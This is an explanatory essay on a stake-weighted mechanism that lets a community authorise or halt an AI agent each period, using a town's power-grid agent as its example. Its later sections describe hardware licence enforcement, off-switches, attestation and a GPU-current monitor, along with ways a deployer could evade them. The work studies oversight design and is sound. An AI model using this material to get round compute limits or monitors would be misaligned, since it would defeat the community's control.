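Theorem 5.7 covers a single period, but the scheme is meant to run for many. The gate links the periods because an agent needs less net support to continue than to start. Getting an agent started can therefore be worth more to its supporters than one period of running.

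In August, each supporter staked 4 and the cold-store owner staked 60, which left net support at 40 and the agent off. The theorem predicts this outcome, since nobody who values a period at 4 would stake more. But if each supporter staked 4.4, their effective support would rise to 110, and net support would reach the start margin of 50. Each supporter would lose 0.4 in the first month. If the owner kept staking 60, the supporters could then keep the agent running by staking 3.2 each, and each would gain 0.8 a month. Each would be 0.4 ahead after two months, so supporters who looked that far ahead would stake the extra amount to start the agent.

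Spending in one period also affects what people can stake in later ones. Supporters spend some of their currency whenever the agent runs, while an objector who stakes a token keeps nearly all of hers. If the operator didn't replace what supporters spent, an objector could wait until they ran short, stake enough to stop the agent, and get her currency back.

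## Fake identities, collusion and low turnout

All the calculations so far assume that each stake comes from a different person. If the cold-store owner could open four accounts and stake 9 from each, she would reverse the original decision without adding to her stake. Her effective support would rise from 36 to (4 × √9)² = 144, against the supporters' 100.

In general, spreading a stake c evenly over k identities gives (k × √(c/k))² = kc, so k identities multiply effective support by k. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. With the earlier start margin of 50 and halt margin of 20, the owner doesn't even need four accounts:

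| Accounts | Stake on each | Effective support against | Net support | If the agent was off | If it was running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 64 | Starts | Keeps running |
| 2 | 18 | 72 | 28 | Stays off | Keeps running |
| 3 | 12 | 108 | −8 | Stays off | Halts |
| 4 | 9 | 144 | −44 | Stays off | Halts |

If the attack works, she pays only for the accounts, because the operator returns every stake after a halt and adds a bonus.

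Supporters can also split their stakes across accounts. Suppose the smallest allowed stake is 1 unit and everybody uses as many accounts as they can fund. The supporters' 20 units then give an effective support of 20² = 400 and the owner's 36 units give 36² = 1,296, so the side with more money wins, as it would under a linear sum.

Buterin and colleagues regard fraud as fatal to quadratic funding without identity checks, and say it would also undermine one person, one vote. In their example, using the mixed formula with α = 0.1, one person poses as 20 contributors who each give x to her own project. She pays 20x and gets back 40x in matched funding. They conclude that she needs about ten identities to break even, but the formula also returns nine-tenths of her donations, so two identities would already make a profit. The gate has no matching pool to steal from, so an attacker would gain control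 of the decision rather than money.

Chandra and colleagues assume that stakeholders are verified and distinct, and rely on an outside system to check this. They say the yes-or-no decision needs little trust because it depends only on that system and the hardware that enforces the safety ceiling. In the town, however, one undetected second account can determine whether the agent starts.

Giving each resident an equal grant of 20 units would stop people from outspending one another, but it would also make a false identity more valuable, because each fake account would bring new units as well as extra weight. Four accounts would hold 80 units and have an effective support of 320, compared with 20 for one account, so an attacker's effective support grows with the square of the number of accounts.

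The town also could not reliably spot the problem by measuring how concentrated the stakes are. In *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) give the example of two people who hold 10 each. If one of them splits her holding into accounts of 9 and 1, standard measures such as the Gini coefficient show more inequality, although nobody's wealth has changed. Yaish and colleagues prove that no measure can both be immune to such splits and fall whenever a richer person gives to a poorer one. Effective breadth, the measure used in the 2026 model, would rise from 1 to 4 if the owner used four accounts, making her look like a small movement.

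### What splitting costs on a blockchain

Under a concave voting rule, each extra token in a blockchain wallet adds fewer votes than the last. Anyone can open any number of wallets, so a holder can gain votes by splitting tokens among several. Some designers have hoped that transaction fees would make splitting too expensive. Austin Bennett, Preston Vander Vos, Mira Belenkiy and Duc V. Le of Circle Research, part of the digital-currency company Circle, examined whether fees do this in *Concave is the New Linear*.

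Their attacker has a budget of a tokens and wants as many votes as possible. She pays p once to set up the attack, then s to move tokens into each wallet and v to vote from it. An even split is best, because a token in a fuller wallet would earn more votes in an emptier one. With n wallets and square-root voting, she gets

n × √((a − p)/n − (s + v))

votes. If she uses too few wallets, she loses votes to the square root, and if she uses too many, fees consume her budget. The best choice is to leave each wallet with a balance equal to its fees, so that half the money goes on fees. Her total is then

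(a − p) / (2√(s + v))

Suppose an attacker has 100 tokens left after set-up and fees are 0.01 tokens per wallet. She can put 0.01 tokens in each of 5,000 wallets and cast 500 votes, while an honest holder of 100 tokens casts 10. With 200 tokens, she casts 1,000 votes and the honest holder about 14. Splitting her tokens makes her votes proportional to her holdings, which the square-root rule was meant to prevent.

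Quadrupling the fees halves her votes but leaves them proportional to her budget. A minimum wallet balance doesn't solve the problem either. Bennett and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on wallet balances, an attacker's power grows at least in proportion to her budget, as long as the rule gives votes to some wallet. A fee that rose with each wallet a person opened could stop her, but the organisation would have to know which wallets were hers.

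They then took the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, from each of five DAOs. For each proposal, they calculated how many votes the participants would have had in total under square-root voting, and how much an attacker would have to spend to match that total.

| DAO | Average cost under one token, one vote | Average cost under square-root voting, with split wallets | Reduction |
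|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 times |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 times |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 times |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 times |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 times |

These reductions have two causes. The square root shrinks the votes of large honest holders, and the attacker can avoid that effect by splitting money across many wallets. For Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, the same $74,900 in a single wallet would have bought about 1/259 of the votes needed, so splitting alone multiplies the attacker's votes by about 259. By the formula, that would take about 134,000 wallets. Because the gate squares the sum of the roots, the same split would multiply effective support by about 67,000.

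The replay assumes that honest holders keep their tokens where they are and vote as they did before. As Bennett and colleagues acknowledge, a visible attack might bring out more voters. But turnout would have to rise enormously to offset a thousandfold reduction in cost.

A few extra accounts are still a danger in a town with a reliable list of residents, although the result about proportional power doesn't carry over, because nobody there can open 134,000 accounts for less than a dollar each. Bennett and colleagues conclude that identity checks protect a vote only if credentials cost more to acquire than control of the decision is worth. In the town, a second account that keeps the agent off for a month saves the owner 36, and it could save her 432 if it stays valid for a year. Recurring authorisation therefore makes a false identity worth more than it would be in a single vote.

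Bennett and colleagues also suggest requiring proposals to pass two counts, one by square roots and one by tokens, since fake identities don't help in the second. In the town, though, the supporters would lose the second count by 20 to 36, so the owner would have a veto without using any fake identities.

### Proving that someone is one person

Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to give each person exactly one credential. Worldcoin scans people's irises, BrightID relies on networks of people who vouch for one another, and Gitcoin Passport (now Human Passport) adds up "stamps", pieces of evidence such as established online accounts. Bennett and colleagues see three problems with these schemes. People have to submit to biometric scans or disclose who they are, those who can't or won't enrol lose their vote, and attackers can still manufacture credentials or buy them from real people.

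Funding platforms now combine several kinds of evidence. Giveth's *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025) reports that, in a round that spring, the donation platform matched donors if a model scored their wallet's past activity at 50 or higher. Donors who scored lower could still qualify by collecting stamps worth at least 15. Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* reports that the model resists fake identities better than stamps do and requires less effort from users.

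That is the platform's own assessment, and the model also has drawbacks. Donors don't have to hand over documents, but a system examines their transactions, and a genuine newcomer with no transaction history will probably score badly. Most of the town's residents would have no such history.

A scheme could also give less weight to accounts that have passed weaker identity checks, as the forum post *Pairwise coordination subsidies* suggests. An attacker would then gain less from a weakly verified account, but a real resident who lacked papers or refused an iris scan would count for less than her neighbours.

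A town could avoid biometrics by using its electoral roll instead, but the roll leaves out commuters, recent arrivals and firms whose owners live elsewhere, all of whom the agent may affect. Verifying identities also doesn't settle how to count a business. If four resident partners own the cold store and each stands to lose 9, they can stake 9 each and reach 144 without fraud.

### Collusion among verified people

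Even perfect identity checks would not stop the owner from asking three friends to help. If each friend stakes 4 units alongside her 36, their effective support is (6 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 144, the same as with her four accounts. If the agent halts, the friends get their stakes back with a bonus, so they lose nothing by helping. Friends who helped the supporters would lose their stakes if the agent ran, because the operator would spend them.

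Buterin and colleagues distinguish collusion among participants with similar goals from bribery by someone who wants a particular outcome. In agent oversight, the most obvious briber is the deployer, which earns money when the agent runs but has no vote. In the July example, the supporters had 100 and the owner 85, and the agent stopped because net support was only 15. If the deployer had paid one indifferent resident to stake a single unit, effective support would have risen to (10 + 1)² = 121 and the agent would have kept running. A bought stake adds more to a side that already has broad support, because its square root is added to everyone else's before the total is squared.

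Buterin and colleagues argue that some cartels tend to collapse unless their members can monitor and punish one another. In their example, 100 people each put $1,000 into a project. The project receives $1 million in matched funding and divides it equally among them, for a gain of $9,000 each. A member who secretly puts in nothing ends up about $800 better off than if she had paid.

Because all contributions in the 2026 model are public, a deployer could wait until the window closes, check who staked what, and pay only those who did as they had agreed. Elections use secret ballots partly to prevent this. The mechanism's operator could hide names and publish only the running total, which contributors need to see for the securities to work. But the deployer could still ask someone for an unusual stake, such as 1.37 units, and watch for the total to rise by that amount.

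People can also trade support. Yu and colleagues analysed voting at Optimism, a blockchain network that asked selected voters to reward useful projects. These voters could not split their tokens among wallets, but they could still gain by trading. Suppose two voters have T tokens each and care about different projects. If each gives half their tokens to the other's project, each project receives 2√(T/2) votes instead of √T, a gain of 41%. Under the gate's formula, each project's effective support would double.

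This kind of trade requires two things to vote on, such as a town's agent for gritting roads and its agent for buses. Even with a single agent, someone who needs it in winter could trade with someone who needs it in summer.

In a single round, each partner has a reason to cheat. Suppose two people have 8 units each and use quadratic funding for their own projects. If each puts 4 into both projects, each project receives 16 and each person gains 8. But if one puts all 8 into her own project while the other honours the deal, the cheat gains 15.3 and the honest partner loses 4. Pasquini shows that such exchanges can be part of a Nash equilibrium when rounds continue indefinitely, presumably because a cheat gives up future trades. Recurring authorisation creates this kind of repetition, and public stakes make cheating easy to see.

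### Discounting support from people who are close

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) argue in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, a summary of their 2022 paper, that stopping fake identities would solve only a small part of the problem, because quadratic funding assumes isolated, selfish contributors. Mathematically, friends who naturally support one another look the same as people who have planned to collude. They therefore propose giving less weight to support from people who are socially close to one another.

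They found that two earlier rules of this type did not meet their definition of collusion resistance, and that under a third, a project could receive a contribution without its funding increasing. They proposed a new rule, connection-oriented cluster matching, which met several such definitions.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich describe what happened when Gitcoin used the new rule. Under ordinary quadratic funding, if every member of a group contributes x, the subsidy grows in proportion to x. The first version of the new rule limited that growth to √x by taking an extra square root when contributors had social connections. But Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that the rule often took the extra root of every contribution, which left projects with nearly equal funding. People at Gitcoin worried that good projects no longer stood out, so the designers replaced this version and gave up its mathematical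 guarantee.

For each pair of groups, the later version adds up the contributions from people who belong to only one of the two, and the subsidy grows only if both groups have such contributors. Miller, Weyl and Kanich suggest that a municipality could use neighbourhoods as its groups.

Suppose the town applied this to the gate. If three of the five supporters live on one street and two on another, the streets contribute 12 and 8, and the effective support is (√12 + √8)² = 39.6 instead of 100. If all five live on the same street, it is 20. Four fake accounts on the owner's own street would get her no more than 36. The rule blocks her attack, but it also prevents the agent from starting in either of the five supporters' cases, even though they have done nothing wrong.

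Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed volunteers, one of whom complained that the rule penalised donors who had independently reached the same conclusion. It could penalise objectors in the same way, since an agent's harms often fall on neighbours.

The town would also need to know which people belong to the same groups. Gitcoin first looked at blockchain records of events and memberships, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then grouped donors who had supported exactly the same set of projects. Colluders could look unrelated under this method if each added a small donation to a different project. Finally, Gitcoin treated each project's donors as a group and gave people who supported several projects a partial membership of each group.

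Of the 38 funding rounds that Gitcoin facilitated after introducing the rule in late 2023, 32 used it or a blend with ordinary quadratic funding, and these distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million awarded. All eight volunteers thought the rule distributed money better than the old formula, and five said it gave a clearer signal of what would benefit the community. This is good evidence that the people running the rounds preferred the rule, but they didn't measure how much collusion it prevented. One of the study's three authors worked part-time at Gitcoin while designing the later version.

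Results from other rounds offer some support. Giveth's *GIV-Earth Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024) reports that 58 of 75 projects received more than they would have under ordinary quadratic funding, and 15 received less. The rule therefore spread money more widely. After a round in October 2025, Giveth searched for fake donors who had passed its identity checks and found that excluding them made no practical difference to the results.

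Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* describes a suspected attack in which 207 wallets, created at about the same time, donated similar amounts to one project and nothing to any other. Gitcoin argues that even if these donors were real, their preferences differed from the wider community's. That may be a good reason to withhold a subsidy. But in oversight, residents who sign up together after a harmful power cut would produce much the same pattern, and the town might need to hear their shared complaint.

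### When few people take part

Half of the volunteers also worried that the new rule gave people less reason to participate, since projects gained less by rallying supporters. This matters for oversight because participation may already be low. On average, only about 5% of circulating tokens are used in a DAO vote, according to a 2024 study by Falk and colleagues that Bennett and colleagues cite. The figure measures tokens, not people, so it doesn't predict turnout in a town. But judging an agent every month would take a lot of residents' time.

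Effective support falls with the square of turnout. If 1,000 supporters each stake 1 unit, their effective support is 1,000,000. If only 5% of them take part, it is 2,500, or one four-hundredth as much. A minimum-support rule prevents a few people with small stakes from starting an agent while everyone else ignores the decision. But if the town sets the minimum too high, a useful agent will stop because its supporters forgot to contribute.

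The rule also does not ensure that participants are representative. Suppose a town of 10,000 sets the minimum effective support at 250,000, which 500 residents, or 5% of the town, can reach by staking 1 unit each. It can also be reached by 250 people staking 4 units each, or by 112 people staking 20 each. If each person's holding is capped at 20 units, the fewest people who can meet the minimum is 112, about 1% of the town, so a deployer's local employees and suppliers might be enough.

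Now suppose the agent costs 2,000 other residents 1 unit each. If they all staked that amount, their effective support would be 4,000,000 and they would easily stop the agent. If only 5% did, their effective support would be 10,000 and the organised 112 would win. Many of the 2,000 might reasonably choose not to stake, because each would lose little from the agent and would also forfeit her stake if it ran.

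Bennett and colleagues also recommend a minimum number of verified participants. This would force the organised group to recruit more people, but the participants could still be unrepresentative. Chandra and colleagues say that designers must plan for legitimacy under low turnout rather than assume it, but they don't propose a method. A town could draw several hundred residents at random each period and pay them to take part, much as courts do with juries. These residents would probably resemble the town more closely than volunteers would, although a deployer trying to buy the decision would have fewer people to bribe.

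## How the decision binds the agent, and where such a scheme could be used

The result has to reach the machines that run the agent, however the town counts its stakes. Chandra and colleagues turn net support into a compute budget, which the operator writes into a licence and the hardware enforces.

### From support to a compute budget

The compute released for a period is

β = D × min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻, μ))

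Here D is 1 if the gate authorises the agent and 0 if it doesn't, and Γ is the safety ceiling. The conversion map ρ turns net support into compute and increases with net support. The subsidy μ sets how much compute each unit of support brings. A foundation, a public computing pool or the deployer could fund the subsidy.

Chandra and colleagues do not specify the shape of ρ. In the simplest case, the budget is μ times net support. Suppose μ is 2 GPU-hours per unit of support (a GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI models), and the ceiling is 150 GPU-hours. The town's net support was 64 in May and 40 in June, so the agent gets 128 GPU-hours and then 80.

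An authorised agent could still get too little compute to run. Suppose it needs at least 60 GPU-hours a month, a minimum that Chandra and colleagues write as h⁰. By their Lemma 3.10, if the ceiling is at least h⁰, every authorised agent gets enough exactly when

ρ(κ_halt, μ) ≥ h⁰

The halt margin is never higher than the start margin, so every authorised agent has net support of at least κ_halt. The smallest budget an authorised agent can receive is therefore the one for net support of κ_halt. If that budget is enough to run on, every authorised agent can run. If it isn't, a running agent whose net support falls to exactly κ_halt is still authorised but cannot run.

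With a halt margin of 20, the condition is 20μ ≥ 60, so μ must be at least 3.

| Case | Net support | Budget if μ = 2 | Budget if μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 64 | 128 | 150 (ceiling) |
| June | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Agent running, one supporter withdraws, owner stakes 36 | 28 | 56, too little | 84 |
| Agent running, exactly at the halt margin | 20 | 40, too little | 60 |

A running agent can lose one supporter and still pass the gate, but with μ at 2, that supporter's withdrawal would stop the agent. The town could prevent this by raising the subsidy to 3 or the halt margin to 30. For an agent starting from a halt, the start margin of 50 applies, and a subsidy of 1.2 would be enough.

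A deployer that pays the subsidy can increase its agent's scale without winning more support. If it raised μ to 7.5, an agent with net support of only 20 would get all 150 hours. A large electorate can also push the budget to its ceiling. If 1,000 supporters each stake 1 unit and nobody objects, net support is 1,000,000, and the agent gets the maximum budget unless the town chooses a much flatter conversion map.

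Losing stakes also change the budget, an effect that the payoffs behind Theorem 5.7 leave out because they treat a period of running as worth the same to a stakeholder at any scale. With μ at 2, the cold-store owner's stake of 36 cuts May's budget from 150 hours to 128. If her losses rise in proportion to the agent's hours, and she loses 36 when it runs for 128 hours, her stake saves her about 6. That is less than she staked, so she would still be better off keeping the 36.

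### The licence and its two loops

A compute licence states which model may run, its budget, the dates between which it may run and any further rules. Chandra and colleagues separate two processes that work at very different speeds:

- The governance loop runs once per period. After a yes, the operator signs a new licence.
- The enforcement loop runs on the hardware each time the model produces output. It subtracts the compute used and halts the agent when the budget or the time runs out.

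The enforcement loop never has to contact the operator, so a broken connection doesn't stop the agent or remove its limits. The budget must be in a unit that hardware can count, such as operations, tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), running time or calls to outside tools.

But an offline licence is hard to revoke. If the agent starts spoiling stock on 3 July, its licence remains valid until the deadline. The operator could instead sign a new one-day licence each day under a monthly decision, and stop signing in an emergency. That would limit the damage, but it would also let the operator pause an agent that residents had authorised.

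### What the hardware can do in 2026

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design for a chip that checks licences:

1. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a random number.
2. Whoever authorises use of the chip signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to a stored usage allowance.
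4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops a piece of logic that the chip needs in order to work.

Each chip would contain thousands of these blocks, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

The design would need additions before a town could use it. The allowance falls with use, not time, so a deployer could save unused compute for a month in which residents had refused the agent. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. The operator would then have to issue a replacement licence and would need to know how much of the budget the agent had already used. A security block also counts operations without identifying which model performs them.

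Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor the instructions and data going in and out. It could apply more detailed rules than a simple counter, including Chandra and colleagues' safety ceiling.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms and classed on-chip metering, embedded off-switches and flexHEG as plausible ideas without working prototypes. Chandra and colleagues therefore overstate progress when they write that such mechanisms now "prototype" the enforcement they need. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another 4 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 2 to 5 years for chips that run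 only workloads a verifier has signed. Licensing could arrive sooner in firmware, the software built into a chip, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes that as less robust than enforcement in hardware.

Workload attestation, which produces evidence of what a chip ran, is further along. The H100 can already prove that it is genuine and runs signed firmware. In April 2026, Ansari considered this unsuitable for large systems because it didn't cover several GPUs working together. That objection no longer applies to agents that fit in one rack of NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection across the whole rack, which according to VentureBeat contains 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors.

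Checking software when it loads doesn't show what it does afterwards. *WarpGuard* (2026) therefore tracks the steps a program takes on the CPU and GPU together. An attacker who controls the hand-off between them can swap one GPU routine for another without the change appearing in the GPU's own record. The prototype runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, which is a small computing board rather than a data-centre system.

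An inspector could also check a GPU from outside by measuring the current it draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded this current over 23.4 hours. A model trained only on recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing prohibited training, even when the operator tried to disguise it. When run as a continuous monitor, the model caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which would be about 80 a month on a GPU in constant use.

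This would help a town detect a deployer secretly training a new model. It probably wouldn't detect a second, unlicensed copy of the agent, because running a model counted as permitted work in the experiment.

Every hardware licence is also limited because it binds a chip rather than an agent. A deployer could move an agent that needs little computing power to older chips that lack the controls. Many agents also use a model that a cloud company serves to thousands of other customers on the same machines, so halting the chips would cut off those customers too.

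For a town, the cloud company is therefore the more practical point of control. Ansari rates billing records and account suspension as deployable now. A contract could require the company to cut off the agent when its GPU-hours or authorisation ran out. The town would have to trust the company, but could start without waiting for new chips.

### Who holds the key

If residents refuse the agent but somebody signs a licence anyway, the agent runs. Chandra and colleagues accept that whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority, and they suggest dividing the key among residents' representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent. Petrie warns that a thief with the key could sign unlimited licences, and that someone who destroyed every copy of it could disable the chips permanently.

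Suppose the town council, a regulator and an escrow agent each hold a share, and any two can sign together. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, offer a way to test such an arrangement. They define a party as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point beforehand, that party could have prevented it whatever the others did. A procedure has k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible parties.

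Suppose the harm is a licence for an AI agent that residents have refused, and the council, the regulator and the escrow agent decide in that order. If the council and the regulator both sign, neither is responsible in this sense, because if either had refused, the escrow agent could have signed with the other. The arrangement still works if one share is lost, but it can leave nobody accountable for a wrongful licence.

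If there are two holders and both must sign, either can block the licence by refusing, so both are responsible. This arrangement, two-oversight, protects the town against one rogue holder but not against both acting together.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever reassigning the steps of a procedure can achieve k-oversight, k parties are enough. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such an assignment or shows that none exists. For the three-step procedure above, their construction gives one body every decision until someone has signed and another body every decision after that. Each can then block the second signature, so the result works like a rule that both must sign.

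The drawback is that either body can also keep an authorised agent off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the same choice for international licences, which might need signatures from every government in a group or only a majority. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

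### Renewing the decision month after month

Because residents must remember to stake every month, one month of forgetting could end a service even if nobody had turned against it. If two of the five supporters had forgotten to stake in June, their side's effective support would have fallen from 100 to 36 and the agent would have halted. Even if they had returned in July and everyone had staked as they actually did in June, the higher start margin would have kept the agent off.

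Residents could leave standing instructions to stake the same amount each month, but an old instruction is weak evidence that anyone has looked at the latest record. Longer staking periods would require less effort from residents but would also give a harmful agent a longer licence.

Some harm will also happen before a halt can take effect, as Chandra and colleagues concede. The budget limits how much compute the agent uses in a month, but not how fast. With two GPUs, the agent could use its 128 GPU-hours in less than three days. The owner's stock might then spoil before most residents had heard of a problem, and stopping the agent wouldn't restore it.

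Dependence on the agent creates another problem. At first, a halt means staff go back to scheduling repair crews by hand. After a few years, those staff may have left, and a halt could mean no schedule at all. Supporters would then value each period more highly because the alternative had got worse, even if the agent hadn't improved. If their valuations rose from 4 to 9 and they staked that much, their effective support would rise from 100 to 225. To stop the agent, the cold-store owner would need to stake more than 205, up from 80.

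*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests softening a remote off-switch by always permitting a basic set of safe actions. A town could similarly let a halted agent send out gritting lorries in an emergency. The formula for released compute gives a refused agent nothing, so the town would have to fund and certify this basic service separately. Keeping staff who can do the work by hand would be a simpler protection, but it would use up some of the savings that made the agent attractive.

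### Which agents suit the scheme

Chandra and colleagues list seven conditions for a suitable agent. It has an identifiable community of stakeholders, and its effects matter but are reversible. Its operation grows or shrinks with its compute. People really disagree about it, and somebody can credibly establish what it did. It runs repeatedly, and the community has the standing to authorise it. They rate eight kinds of agent on five of these conditions:

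| Agent | Defined community | Reversible effects | Scales with compute | Contested | Outcomes can be established | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City or grid resource allocation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| DAO treasury or protocol settings | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Shared scientific computing or automated laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong |
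| Maintenance of open-source software | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Control of environmental systems or infrastructure | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Medium |
| Community content moderation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Medium |
| Public services such as benefits | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Medium |
| Member-owned business | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Medium |

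They don't explain how they combined the ratings, but every strong fit has no "no" ratings and at most one "partly". Content moderation differs from software maintenance only in the last condition, because people can't easily agree whether a moderation decision did harm. All eight agents have a defined community, so the table doesn't show how much that condition matters. Personal assistants fail instead because they serve one person and leave nothing to decide collectively.

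### A power grid and a chatbot

The town's agent, which shares out spare grid capacity, has the best ratings in the table. The town could draw an electorate from its list of electricity customers, and meters record who lost power and when. The decision recurs naturally, and the cold store and its neighbours have a real dispute.

Two of the ratings still look optimistic. Restoring power after a cut doesn't replace stock that has spoiled, and a cut could kill someone who depends on medical equipment at home. A town would have to exclude such customers from the agent's control before any vote.

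Limiting compute is also a crude way to control this agent. The agent might use as much compute to cut power to one customer as to a hundred. If halving its budget made it recalculate every ten minutes instead of every five, it might allocate power worse without becoming any safer. The budget would then be useful mainly for turning the agent on or off.

A yes-or-no decision also doesn't change the agent's goals. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that periodic approvals come too late, because designers have already chosen what the system will optimise. Santoro imagines a city platform that gradually moves investment towards neighbourhoods already doing well, though no single decision is clearly wrong. The cold-store owner might be content with an agent that couldn't cut her power at peak hours. The licence can include such rules, but Chandra and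 colleagues don't describe how residents would choose them.

A general chatbot fails almost every test. Its users live in many countries, and the people it might harm, such as the targets of a fraud, may never have used it, so it has no definable electorate. Harm is also not proportional to compute. An answer that helps a fraudster might use a few hundred tokens, while millions of harmless answers use most of the budget. Halving the budget would deprive many people of a useful service without making the remaining answers safer. The worst misuse could also be catastrophic.

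Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm because the scheme relies on learning from one period and correcting the decision in the next. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each month, or about 11% over a year. Until the disaster, its record could look the same as a safe agent's, giving residents no reason to change their stakes. Afterwards, neither a refund nor a new vote could undo the harm.

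A compute ceiling would not be enough to prevent such harm, since a catastrophic action might need very little compute. The evaluators would have to refuse certification altogether, so the protection is only as reliable as their judgement.

### Three routes to adoption

A company has little reason to let outsiders halt its product. Chandra and colleagues see three ways the scheme might still come into use, and they add a cap on liability to make deployers more willing to participate.

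A regulator could require such a scheme for certain high-impact agents and put an independent body in charge. Chandra and colleagues compare this with environmental permits and with the data-safety monitoring boards that oversee clinical trials. These panels of independent experts review results while a trial is under way and can recommend stopping it. The boards are a good precedent for permission that depends on continuing review, but a weaker one for public stakes, because experts advise on the trial and patients don't pay to influence them.

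Recent rules for AI chips show how a voluntary tool can become compulsory. In May 2026, Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's software for monitoring GPUs in data centres, became generally available (NVIDIA, 2026). Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that an optional tool would do much to stop smuggling, since operators could decline to use it. In December, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the announcement came as Congress prepared to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

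The requirement concerns where chips are, not what users may run on them. Jacobs notes that the software cannot disable a GPU, and according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. A regulator that wanted compute licences would need much more, but the episode suggests that a dominant supplier can spread a control quickly once governments press for it.

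Communities that run their own agents, such as municipalities, scientific consortia, cooperatives and DAOs, could adopt the scheme voluntarily. Chandra and colleagues say that this coerces nobody because the customers and the electorate are the same people. That is true of the community as a whole, but the cold-store owner never chose the agent and can't escape it without moving her business. A town would still need to protect outvoted residents, for example by exempting some of them from power cuts.

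An AI laboratory could also use a reduced version as an internal checkpoint for a risky agent. This would be the easiest option because it needs no public electorate, but the people the agent affects would have no say in whether it runs.

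## Judging what the agent did: forecasts, harm findings and liability

Suppose the agent has run for a month, and the cold-store owner reports that it cut her power on three hot afternoons, spoiling stock worth 36. The deployer blames a faulty compressor. The town has to decide who is right, because the deployer may lose its bond and residents will want to know before they stake again.

Chandra and colleagues separate facts that hardware can attest from judgements that only people can make. Hardware records can identify the model and the compute it used, and can show whether the agent followed some simple procedures, such as using only approved tools. Cryptography protects these records, so residents don't have to trust the deployer's account of them. But the records can't establish whether the compressor would have failed anyway. An audit, a court or something similar has to decide that,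 and residents have to trust whoever runs it.

| Part of the scheme | What it relies on | If verdicts on harm are unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for the period | Stakes, identity checks and the safety certificate | Works for this period |
| Compute limit | Hardware | Works |
| Cap on the deployer's liability | Hardware records | Still protects the deployer |
| Bond and compensation | Verdict on harm | Fails |
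| Forecasts scored against outcomes | Verdict on harm | Fails |
| Forecasts scored against other people's reports | Those reports | Still pays out |

Authorisation can work without a harm finding only within a single period. In the 2026 model, residents judge the agent partly by earlier harm findings, so a flawed finding in June can distort the stakes in July.

The third and fourth rows together are more worrying, because if auditors miss most of the harm, the deployer keeps its bond and is still protected from other claims. Chandra and colleagues therefore want outcomes as clear as whether the grid stayed up or a treasury lost money, and they consider the scheme unsuitable where harm is diffuse, delayed or disputed.

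### Challenges and appeals

In the 2026 model, a finding of harm starts as a claim that others can challenge within a set time, with an appeal to a slower, more trusted process. An auditor might accept the owner's claim within days, and a tribunal would examine the compressor only if the deployer objected. The deployer loses its bond only if the finding stands. This lets the town settle clear cases cheaply and use the expensive process only for real disputes.

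Chandra and colleagues leave open who may bring a challenge and who pays for it. Suppose a challenge costs 5 and the bond is 60. The deployer will contest a finding whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above one in twelve, but a resident who lost 2 will not contest an auditor's mistake. Challenges during the window would therefore be more likely to correct errors that hurt the deployer than errors that hurt residents with small losses, unless the town repaid successful challengers or let residents bring claims together.

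Appeals also take time. In the model, all claims are resolved before the next period begins, but a serious appeal could easily last longer than a month. Residents would then have to stake without knowing the outcome of the appeal.

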